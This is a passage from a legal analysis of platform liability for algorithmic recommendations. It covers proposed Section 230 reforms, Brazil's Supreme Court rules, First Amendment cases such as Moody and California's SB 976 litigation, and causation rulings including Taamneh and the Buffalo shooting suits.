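The Algorithm Accountability Act has the same problem on a larger scale. It would withdraw (c)(1) from any platform that "violates" the duty of care, without limiting the loss to claims about that violation. PolicyRisk's *Algorithm Accountability Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, assumes that the platform would lose immunity only for those claims, which is probably what the sponsors intended. But under the literal text, a platform that carelessly recommended one dangerous video could have to defend a libel suit over a post it had only hosted. Congress could fix both bills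 with a few words limiting the loss of immunity to claims about the recommendation.

Immunity under the 2025 bill depends on whether the platform took reasonable care, and this problem is harder to fix. A judge could seldom decide that question without evidence about how the company designed and tested its software, so the platform could seldom end a weak case early.

The size limits also have odd effects. The 2021 bills exempt any service that stayed within the limit in at least three of the past twelve months, so a fast-growing platform would keep its protection for its first nine months above the limit. The 2025 bill counts registered accounts, which accumulate over the years, so an old forum could exceed the limit of one million even if few people still use it.

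### Progress in Congress and the repeal bills

The House version of the Dangerous Algorithms Act had 37 cosponsors, all Democrats, and saw no action after March 2021, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2154*. The Malicious Algorithms Act did not advance beyond a subcommittee (The Lobby's *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. PolicyRisk still listed the Algorithm Accountability Act as "Introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

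Other members of Congress want to end Section 230 altogether. Ten senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) in December 2025. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after being enacted so that people harmed online could sue, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. A House bill by Harriet Hageman, a Republican, would end the protection after 31 December 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* (2026). It had no cosponsors and had not left committee by April 2026.

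Repeal would remove the statutory protection for both hosting and recommending and return courts to the rules of the CompuServe and Prodigy cases. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, senators of both parties largely rejected repeal but did not agree on a smaller change (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*). Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, had once called for total repeal but now feared that platforms would censor more to avoid lawsuits. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute suggested making the immunity conditional on privacy, transparency and letting users move their data and contacts to a competing service. Her proposal would not require Congress to define a recommendation, but it would give the restaurant owner no claim against a platform that met the conditions.

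The measure with the best chance of passing this year is narrower. Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote a bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill now contains it. Because the bill covers facilitating as well as promoting, a platform could be liable for reckless hosting. The bill does not need to define recommending because it limits liability by the type of harm and the platform's state of mind.

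### Brazil's rule on paid promotion

Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that the article was partly unconstitutional because it protected fundamental rights and democracy too weakly. The court revised its replacement rules and declared them final on 17 June 2026. They are to apply until the legislature passes a new law.

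The final text, in Toffoli's *Proposta Consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, treats platforms differently according to what they carry and how it spreads:

- For most unlawful posts, a platform is liable jointly with the author if it leaves the post up after a private complaint. It can escape by showing that, after a careful review, it had reasonable doubt that the post was unlawful.
- For defamation, the victim still needs a court order, though the platform may remove the post after a complaint. Once a court has found an accusation unlawful, social networks must remove identical copies when someone notifies them.
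- For paid advertisements and boosts, and for "artificial mechanisms" that spread unlawful content, the law presumes that the platform was at fault, and nobody has to complain first. The platform escapes liability if it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the content unavailable.
- For a closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism and serious offences against children, a platform is liable for a systemic failure to prevent or remove the material.
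- Email, private messaging, closed video meetings and other services that do not interfere in the flow of information keep the old rule, under which liability requires a court order.

According to STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the court presumes liability for paid content because the platform approves the advertising. That reasoning does not extend to an ordinary feed, where nobody at the company approves each post. Engagement ranking alone therefore triggers no presumption, and Brazil's clearest distinction is between paid and unpaid recommendation.

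The June 2026 revision made this line firmer. The 2025 version presumed liability, which could suggest that a platform might have to pay without being at fault. It also referred to artificial distribution networks of "chatbots or bots", and a plaintiff might have argued that a recommender system was one of them. According to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*, the judges changed this wording to avoid implying that automation is unlawful in itself.

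The exemption for services that don't interfere in the flow of information comes closer to separating hosting from recommending. Baker McKenzie calls it a novel concept, and the court did not define interference. A site that stores files for its customers should qualify, while a feed that reorders posts to hold attention should not. There are arguments both ways for a forum that deletes spam and lists the remaining posts by date.

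Platforms had 60 days from 18 June 2026 to put the duties on grave crimes into practice (Coutinho, 2026, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*). The judges did not specify what a valid complaint must contain or how quickly a platform must respond to one. The government had issued two decrees on platforms that year, and in July the organisation ABLE sued to suspend them. It argued that the government had not assessed the decrees' impact and that they could favour the largest companies and drive out small ones (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*).

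### The definitions applied to hard cases

The table applies the definitions to eight cases. For the American bills, "covered" means the platform could lose its immunity, if it is large enough and the claim concerns a harm on the bill's list. For Brazil, "presumed fault" means the platform can be liable even if nobody complained first. No court has applied the American bills, so those answers are inferences from their wording.

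| Case | Dangerous Algorithms Act | Malicious Algorithms Act | Algorithm Accountability Act | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Exempt | Arguably covered | Exempt | No presumption |
| Search results | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt for the first results only | No presumption, unless someone paid for the result |
| A "most viewed" list | Exempt | Not covered if the same for everyone | Not covered if the same for everyone | No presumption, unless bots inflated the count |
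| A spam filter that works the same way for everyone | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered | No presumption |
| Demoting posts that this viewer would probably report | Covered | Covered if other posts rise materially | Covered | No presumption |
| Friend suggestions | Covered | Covered | Covered | No presumption |
| A paid boost to selected users | Probably covered | Covered if targeted with data about each user | Covered if targeted with personal data | Presumed fault |
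| The false accusation pushed into strangers' feeds | No, because libel is not on the list | Yes, if it caused the restaurant owner severe distress | No, because she suffered no bodily injury | No presumption; she needs a court order |

Public Knowledge shares Goldman's objection that recommending is editorial judgement. Legislators can still treat two kinds of editorial judgement differently if judges can tell them apart, and in several rows of the table they could. All three bills exempt at least the first results of a search, and all three cover friend suggestions because their definitions mention accounts or other users as well as posts. Congress could therefore adopt Judge Katzmann's view of introductions without asking courts to decide whether introducing people is publishing.

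The first row shows where the Malicious Algorithms Act covers too much. A list of posts from followed accounts relies on information specific to an individual, namely whom she follows. The bill has no exemption for sorting by date, so a platform that removed its engagement ranking to avoid liability might still be making personalised recommendations under the bill. The other two bills avoid this by exempting chronological feeds.

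The Dangerous Algorithms Act has a different fault. It exempts ranking only if a reasonable user could understand the basis for it from the display alone. A spam filter can't meet that test without showing spammers how to evade it, so a platform that filtered its feed could lose immunity for a terrorist post the filter missed. That would recreate the result of the 1995 Prodigy ruling. A legislature that borrowed the definition would need a separate exemption for filters.

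The same test also exempts too much. It allows sorting by views or "a similar usage metric", which probably includes replies. A platform could stop using predictions and rank posts by total replies, and the accusation against the restaurant owner might then top the list for everyone. The list would be easy to understand, but no less harmful to her. Techdirt's *Another Section 230 Reform Bill* makes the related criticism that the bill targets the spread of extreme speech rather than any danger inherent in algorithms.

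The other two bills do not cover engagement ranking that is the same for everyone, because their definitions depend on personal information. Judge Nelson similarly distinguished tailored from untailored algorithms, while Judge Berzon would exclude both kinds from the immunity. If Nelson was right that Facebook's 2009 algorithm was not tailored to individuals, neither bill would cover it, however many people in Myanmar it led to read hateful posts. A company could also evade the bills by replacing each viewer's predicted reactions with the average for all users, though this would make the feed somewhat less appealing.

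Demotion is the hardest case, because lowering one post raises the posts below it. The word "material" in the Malicious Algorithms Act helps a little, since a post that rises from fifth place to fourth gains little prominence. Under the Algorithm Accountability Act, a platform could argue that demoting dangerous posts is part of reasonable care, but it would have to prove this in court.

A simpler definition would count a post as recommended only when a platform shows it to someone who neither follows its author nor searched for it. Platforms already record whether a user did either, and X's ranking code treats strangers' posts differently from posts by followed accounts. The definition would cover Nylah Anderson's For You page and exclude spam filters and chronological feeds. However, it would miss a platform that ranks the angriest posts first among those from pages a user once joined,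 which is roughly what the Rohingya plaintiffs described. Someone who follows a page has asked to see its posts, but not to have the platform pick out the most provocative ones.

The bills also differ in which harms they cover, which matters more to victims than how they define ranking. The Dangerous Algorithms Act lists the terrorism statute, so it would have removed Facebook's immunity in *Force*, but it would not help Tawainna Anderson. The Algorithm Accountability Act was designed for cases like hers, but it excludes libel, fraud and depression that causes no physical harm. The Malicious Algorithms Act has the widest reach. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, noted that YouTube could be liable under it for recommending a defamatory video, because defamation often causes severe emotional injury. The restaurant owner could rely on the Act if she could prove severe distress. A company that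 owned a restaurant chain could not unless the accusation also distressed someone who worked there, because a company cannot itself suffer distress.

EFF opposed the Malicious Algorithms Act under the heading "Personalized Recommendations Aren't The Problem", and argued for a strong privacy law and more competition instead. Those reforms could weaken engagement ranking by limiting the data it uses, but they would take longer to help anyone and would not help people a recommendation has already injured.

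### When the platform's software writes the words

These definitions concern words that users supplied, but platforms also show text that their own software writes, including AI summaries above search results, chatbot answers that draw on users' posts, and advertisements that AI has reworded. Section 230 does not protect a platform's own words, so a platform may lose its immunity for what its software writes, even in a circuit that protects everything its software ranks.

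The first rulings have come in advertising cases. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. P. Casey Pitts, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's tools might have contributed to the advertisements' illegality by optimising their appearance to attract engagement.

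On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same court, decided two cases brought by victims of similar frauds. In both, scammers had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their own shares. One advertisement in *Bouck v. Meta* appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, promising free trading lessons with daily returns of 30 to 40 per cent. The investors blamed three of Meta's tools, which Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes:

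- Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will work best for each viewer.
- Dynamic Creative combines images, text and sound that the advertiser supplied into new versions.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images.

Seeborg relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked for an advertisement offering 10 per cent weekly returns. Advantage+ Creative produced some versions with that offer and others with wording the journalist had not written, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg concluded that this promise "was all Meta" and allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud to proceed.

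In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the other case, the plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed their claims, citing *Dyroff* and *Doe v. Grindr*. He held that the tools for spreading advertisements were "content neutral on their own" because the scammers alone had chosen the false statements. He thus reached opposite results on similar frauds on the same day, because one group of plaintiffs blamed Meta's part in writing the advertisements and the other blamed its part in distributing them. According to Finnegan, an intellectual-property law firm, he let the *Suddeth* plaintiffs amend their complaint, and they may be able to use *Bouck* as a model.

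The distinction is sound for Advantage+ Creative but less so for the other tools. A new false promise is itself part of the fraud, which satisfies the material contribution test. A better layout, like a high place in a feed, attracts more victims without making any statement false. *Forrest* goes further on this point than was necessary in *Bouck* and is hard to reconcile with *Dyroff*.

Lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that an AI tool should count as neutral because it depends on what the advertiser types and works the same way whether or not the advertiser's purpose is lawful. But the open comment box on Roommates.com was neutral because users wrote everything in it. If an AI tool turned "good prices" into "cures cancer", the fact that it embellished every advertiser's text would be no defence. Their argument is stronger when the advertiser supplied the lie and the software only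 corrected its grammar. A plaintiff should therefore have to show that the AI added something unlawful to the version of the ad she saw.

Seeborg also found that Meta could have had actual knowledge of the fraud, because its automated review had passed advertisements that were "facially ridiculous". Meta replied that no person had looked at them, which Seeborg called "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for reviewing advertisements by machine instead of not reviewing them at all. Wilkinson had feared the same disincentive in *Zeran*. A narrower rule would count the score that the software gave an advertisement as knowledge, but would not count what a careful person would have noticed.

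The investors' success was short-lived, because on 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 law that bars many state-law suits over false statements in securities sales. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was about securities fraud. A second judge agreed in two similar suits in July (Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The 1998 law would not block suits over a fake medicine or a sham holiday let, so *Bouck*'s reasoning on Section 230 could still help other victims, although a trial judge's ruling binds no other court.

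Goldman reads *Bouck* as suggesting that Section 230 protects a model's verbatim copies of existing material but not the new text it writes. Suppose a customer asks the platform's chatbot about the restaurant. If the chatbot quotes the false post and names its author, the platform has a good argument that the information still comes from a user, as it would in search results. If the chatbot accurately paraphrases the post as one user's accusation, the platform has written the sentence but the user supplied the falsehood, so courts could reasonably disagree about whether the platform is still immune.

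The restaurant owner's case improves if the chatbot drops the attribution and states as fact that she launders money, because the software has turned one person's accusation into its own assertion. Her case is strongest if the chatbot adds that a court convicted her, which nobody had posted. Because no other provider supplied that claim, the platform would have no Section 230 defence for it, and she could sue over it without Congress having to define recommending.

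## Whether the First Amendment protects recommendations

If Congress or the Supreme Court removed recommendations from Section 230's protection, platforms would defend themselves with the First Amendment, which forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech. It also limits lawsuits between private parties, because a court that makes a company pay for what it published is using government power. Mike Masnick predicted that, because of this protection, most suits over recommendations would fail even without Section 230. Whether he is right depends on whether choosing posts for someone counts as speech, and on how far the law can hold speakers liable for harm their speech causes.

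### What Moody decided and left open

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block them. The appeals court that upheld the Texas law thought content moderation was "not speech". In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court (2024) set aside that ruling and a conflicting one on Florida's law. NetChoice had challenged every application of both laws, but neither appeals court had considered how they might affect services such as Gmail, Venmo or Uber. All nine justices agreed on this outcome, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*.

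Justice Elena Kagan then explained why the Texas ruling was wrong, so that the lower court would not repeat the error. She relied on cases about older media, which held that Florida could not make the *Miami Herald* print a candidate's reply to its criticism, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a group whose message they rejected. In both cases, the state had tried to change a compilation of other people's contributions. Kagan treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as similar compilations, even though they accept most posts. But she also cited a case in which law schools had to admit military recruiters, because a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews. She noted that a company may be speaking when it performs one function but not when it performs another.

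Four justices joined all of her opinion, so a majority of five agreed on how these principles apply to feeds. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and two others, called that discussion nonbinding because the Court had already decided the case on another ground.

The feeds Kagan discussed apply written rules about unwelcome content. In a footnote she set aside feeds that respond only to what users do online, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who supplied one of the five votes, wrote separately about the question this left open. She accepted that a company speaks when its software carries out a rule that people at the company chose, such as removing posts that support a particular cause. She was less sure about software that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like", or about an AI model told to remove "hateful"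 posts and left to decide what is hateful.

Most feeds combine the platform's own judgments with predictions about each viewer. In the worked example, people at the platform decided to weight a reply ten times as heavily as a like, and the model used each viewer's history to predict who would reply. *Moody* gives strong protection to a platform's rules on what to exclude but leaves open how much protection the rest of the formula has.

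### California's law on personalised feeds

Courts are now considering that question in a dispute over SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which California passed in 2024. The law forbids platforms to give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Searches, private messages and posts by creators the minor has asked to see are exempt. The law therefore allows a list of posts from accounts the minor follows, but not one ranked by the minor's predicted reactions. Until the end of 2026, it applies only to users a platform knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must treat everyone as a minor unless they have reasonably determined otherwise.

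NetChoice sued, and on 9 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the rules on feeds (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2025). Judge Ryan Nelson reasoned that whether a feed is speech depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not litigate the point for its members, and that it had too little evidence to challenge the law as a whole. He wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that only responds to users' behaviour "probably is not expressive".

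The panel blocked a different rule, which would have hidden like counts from minors. Nelson held that this rule restricted what a platform could say about a post, so it faced strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. The rule failed that test. A requirement that minors' accounts be private by default survived intermediate scrutiny, the looser test for rules that do not depend on what speech says. Meta has since agreed to hide teenagers' like counts in its settlement with the states, so California obtained by negotiation something it probably could not have required by statute.

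NetChoice argued in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that the panel had read *Moody* too narrowly. Meta, Google, and TikTok also accepted the invitation to litigate individually and filed their own suits. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) cites the ruling that it had to take part itself.

### Why Judge Davila found no expression

Each company then had to explain what its feed expresses. TikTok said that showing a video expresses that the video is consistent with its values and that the viewer will probably find it informative or entertaining. YouTube and Meta gave similar accounts of matching material to a person's interests. Judge Edward Davila rejected all three accounts in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026). He reasoned that the companies say they show people "blank" because it is interesting, but software fills in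 the blank from the user's own record. A person gets a run of cat videos because of that record, not because the company's leaders like cats. The feed is therefore "merely a mirror" of the user's interests.

The companies replied that engineers had chosen the goals, and that nobody could separate personalisation from moderation. Davila thought the record showed separate stages. YouTube, for instance, first excludes videos that break its guidelines and then ranks the rest. The first stage expresses a view, for example that hate speech is bad, and SB 976 does not regulate it. He also pointed out that a platform may condemn self-harm content in its rules while its recommender system promotes it, which makes it hard to treat the ranking as the company's opinion. He held that the engineers' decision to maximise engagement is not a message.

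His account fits the cat videos better than it fits the formula. X's programmers added something of their own when they decided that one predicted report should weigh hundreds of times as much as a predicted like, a choice that no user's history dictated. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), Clay Calvert, a legal scholar writing for the American Enterprise Institute, objects to the judge's emphasis on whether a decision has a "moral valence". A radio station that plays whatever its listeners enjoy makes no moral judgement about the songs, yet its playlist is surely speech. Protection does not require a clear message either, since the parade organisers were protected even though they had admitted almost everyone. In 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma held that even Google's PageRank, a score that software calculates for each web page, was a protected opinion.

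Davila is more persuasive on how little the law interferes with a platform's own views. Texas wanted to make companies carry posts they disliked, whereas SB 976 restricts the data they may use and still lets a platform remove a self-harm video or demote it for everybody. That is a good reason for a lenient test, but it doesn't show that ranking isn't speech. A court could accept that personalised feeds are expression and still uphold the law under intermediate scrutiny, much as the Supreme Court in 1997 upheld rules requiring cable companies to carry local stations. California would then have to produce evidence that the feeds harm children and that the law restricts no more speech than it needs to.

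The companies also invoked minors' own right to receive lawful speech. Davila answered that teenagers can search for anything the feed would have shown them. Calvert objects that the law stops minors from finding speech efficiently, and a search box is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. But a parent can restore the feed, and minors can still follow accounts, so the law burdens them less than a ban would.

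Davila refused again on 21 August to suspend the law during the companies' appeal, because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). Meta told the Ninth Circuit that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). In September a group of professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, argued in support of the companies that the First Amendment covers "both what to say and how to say it", including which messages belong together, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). Another group of scholars, led by EPIC (2026), had told Davila in March that profiling people's behaviour is not expression. The appeal was still pending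 on 6 October, when California filed its defence of the law, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Davila's order is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the result.

The outcome will affect other states, 24 of which supported California in the 2025 appeal. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 also requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds, and takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Utah instead ordered platforms to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling for minors. A federal judge blocked that law in September 2024 because it applied only to sites for social interaction, which he considered a content-based distinction. Nelson rejected a similar objection to SB 976, partly because California's definition also covers sites that are not social media.

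### Libel and the fault of a recommender

A lawsuit over a post can raise a First Amendment question even if ranking is not the platform's speech. The post is still its author's speech, and the bookseller in *Smith v. California* had constitutional protection although he had not written the books he sold. Awarding damages for what a post says would discourage platforms from carrying similar posts.

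Newspapers have full First Amendment rights but still have to pay for some libels, depending on whom they defame and how careless they were. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* the Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended this rule to public figures and defined recklessness as having serious doubts about the truth. For private people, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states choose a lower standard, provided they require some fault, and most states use negligence.

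*Sullivan* also bears on whether a company's automated predictions can show actual malice. Nobody at the *Times* had checked the articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement. The Court held that this was not actual malice, which had to be "brought home to the persons" responsible for publishing the advertisement. By that reasoning, a prediction stored on a platform's servers that users will report a post does not prove that anyone at the company doubted the post. A senator who sued the platform for recommending a defamatory post would almost certainly lose unless employees had looked at it.

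The restaurant owner is a private person, so she would need to prove only negligence. That is difficult for the period before she complains, because a reasonable company cannot investigate every accusation it ranks. She might argue that giving replies so much weight was itself careless, but a jury would have to find that the company should have foreseen that this would promote false accusations along with genuine debate. Her case is much stronger once she has sent a complaint with evidence. Because money laundering is a matter of public concern, she would probably have to prove the accusation false, and could recover punitive damages only by proving actual malice.

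### Incitement, dangerous ideas and bad advice

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Some of the posts the Rohingya plaintiffs described might meet that test if they called for an attack that night. The platform's recommendation of those posts probably would not, because promoting posts that get replies does not show an intent to cause violence, even if the platform knows that hatred spreads. A theory that hatred built up over several years also fails the imminence requirement.

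Courts have been almost as protective of speech when nobody intended harm. In 1981 a fourteen-year-old boy died after copying a form of self-strangulation he had read about in *Hustler*, which had warned readers not to try it. A jury found for his mother, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) because the article had not incited anyone. Nylah Anderson's death closely resembles his, but *Hustler* did not choose the boy as a reader, whereas TikTok allegedly picked the video for a ten-year-old after learning that children had died.

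That difference may matter. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey, after one of them forced another driver off the road to his death. The court held that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it. Unlike the station, which created its contest, TikTok did not create the challenge. A narrow duty not to recommend a known deadly game to young children would suppress little speech, since the platform could still host the videos and adults could still watch them. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such a duty is constitutional.

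*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned mistaken advice. Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. Putnam bought the book from a British publisher and distributed it in America, but did not write or edit it. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product and held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. It relied mainly on ordinary injury law, adding that the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" supported the same result.

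If a feed recommended a video with the same mistake, *Winter* would protect the platform from a claim that it should have checked the video. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. Plaintiffs with design claims can cite that passage when a time limit or parental control doesn't work. The passage is less useful against a feed that holds a child's attention, because the feed was designed to do that.

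A publisher can also take on more responsibility by vouching for something. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over slippery shoes that carried the magazine's seal. A platform that labelled a video "safe to try at home" would be in a similar position, while recommending a video in a feed suggests only that the viewer may want to watch it.

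Advertising has less First Amendment protection than other speech, so platforms are more exposed to liability for advertisements. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld damages against a magazine for printing a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. The court held that a publisher can be liable if the danger is apparent from the advertisement itself, without investigation. That standard would cover a paid boost of an obviously criminal offer, and it might cover the scam advertisements that Judge Seeborg called "facially ridiculous." It probably would not cover the rival's boost of the money-laundering story, because nothing in the text shows that the story is false.

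Masnick's prediction is therefore right about most suits over lawful but dangerous ideas, and about libels nobody has reported. It is less convincing for suits by private people who have complained, suits by victims of blatant scams, and design claims that do not depend on what any post says. A First Amendment defence also takes longer than a Section 230 defence, because judges often need evidence about what a company knew, or how its algorithm works, before they can rule on it.

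### Claiming the speech in one court and disowning it in another

Justice Thomas's complaint that platforms take responsibility for their feeds only when it suits them is now common. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, gives much the same reply as Goldman, that choosing other people's posts does not make them the platform's words. The parade organisers in Boston could claim the parade as their own without adopting the message of every banner in it.

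In American courts, judicial estoppel can stop a party that has persuaded one court of something from arguing the opposite in another. It would rarely apply to platforms, because a platform can choose which posts to show without having written them. TikTok also lost its argument before Davila, so that argument could not be the basis for estoppel in a later case.

The charge is stronger on two narrower points. First, if TikTok's feed conveys that each video is consistent with the company's values, then it conveyed that about the Blackout Challenge, which TikTok would never tell a jury. The claim is plausible only about the feed as a whole. Second, platforms keep their Section 230 protection in the Ninth Circuit partly because their algorithms treat lawful and unlawful posts alike, but in the SB 976 case they describe ranking as the work of engineers pursuing editorial goals. Nelson has said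 he would like to reconsider the immunity in a case where a platform promoted posts because of its own values. The evidence that Google, Meta and TikTok filed against California's law could help a plaintiff bring such a case.

States face the reverse difficulty. If California persuades the Ninth Circuit that a feed only passes on what others supply, platforms can cite that finding in a damages suit as proof that the information came from someone else. Judge Matey's theory that targeting is conduct would let a state deny platforms both First Amendment and Section 230 protection, but only for their choice of audience.

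## Whether recommendations cause the harm

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 and the First Amendment still has to prove that the platform caused the injury. American courts require proof of cause in fact, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened without what the platform did, and of proximate cause, meaning that the harm was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the platform responsible.

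The restaurant owner could probably show both. The accusation hurts her when customers read it, the platform's logs record how many strangers saw it in their feeds, and lost bookings are a predictable result. Lawsuits over killings and suicides are harder because somebody who saw the posts then chose to act. The plaintiffs have to show that ranking changed what that person saw, that seeing it changed what the person believed or felt, and that the change led to the act. Researchers have good evidence that ranking changes what people see, mixed evidence that exposure changes attitudes, and very little evidence that connects a ranking system to violence or self-harm.

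### Taamneh and Gonzalez

On 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases about platforms and the Islamic State. In the first, the family of one of the 39 people murdered by a gunman in an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017 sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They brought their claim under a 2016 law that lets American victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies knew the Islamic State used their services and that recommender systems delivered its posts to sympathetic viewers.

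The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, looked at whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack, whereas the Ninth Circuit had looked mainly at how valuable the platforms were to the Islamic State. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used any of the three platforms. Thomas described the recommender systems as part of the infrastructure through which all content passed, and as "agnostic as to the nature of the content". In his view, matching some Islamic State posts with some users did not turn passive help into active abetting.

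That ruling concerned taking part in a crime, which requires a guilty state of mind, so it does not settle whether a careless platform can be liable for negligence. Thomas also left open the possibility that a platform could be liable if it deliberately promoted a particular terrorist group. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote a brief concurrence emphasising the decision's limits, as the Transnational Litigation Blog noted in *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

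A later essay on the same blog, *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?*, argues that the Court was wrong to regard recommender systems as passive. Thomas's description fits software that its makers switch on and leave alone better than it fits X, which changed the weights in its scoring formula between August and December 2026. Revising a formula after seeing which posts it spreads is active conduct, though it doesn't necessarily amount to helping a terrorist.

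In the other case, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to consider how Section 230 applied to YouTube's recommendations. Islamic State attackers killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, and 129 other people in Paris in 2015. Her family conceded that their aiding-and-abetting claims were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*, and they had not challenged the Ninth Circuit's rejection of their claims that Google shared advertising revenue with Islamic State. The Court concluded that their complaint seemed to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", declined to address Section 230, and sent the case back.

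### The Buffalo shooting

New York's highest court similarly decided a case about recommendations mainly on causation in November 2026. On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people and wounded three others at a Tops supermarket in Buffalo. He later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, alleging that their platforms encouraged compulsive use and promoted extreme posts. A trial judge let the suits proceed in 2024, but an intermediate court, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them under Section 230 in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

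The plaintiffs' lawyers tried to avoid Section 230 by keeping the posts out of the claim. In the plaintiffs' brief to the highest court, the law firm Gupta Wessler (2026) argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of content and that the addiction proximately caused the shooting. The firm argued in the alternative that the claims could survive even if content was part of the causal chain.

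The plaintiffs' main argument eased the Section 230 problem but made causation harder to prove. Compulsive scrolling does not by itself give anyone a reason to murder Black shoppers, and a boy who compulsively watched cooking videos would presumably not have done it. The content of the posts explains the choice of victims, but the more a plaintiff relies on that content, the more the suit looks like one about content. Almost anyone who sues over an attack by a radicalised user will face the same difficulty.

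New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed all the claims by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the votes as three, one and three, because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the unsigned majority opinion but also wrote her own. The claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed because the plaintiffs had not specified any addictive features on those services. The majority rejected the claims against the remaining companies, including Meta, Google and Reddit, on causation rather than Section 230. It held that Gendron's crime was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they had designed their platforms, and was "so extraordinary" that it broke the causal chain, so there was nothing for a jury to decide.

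A footnote limits that holding to the case's "unusual facts", in which the features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. So a teenager who sues over her own depression can still argue causation in New York.

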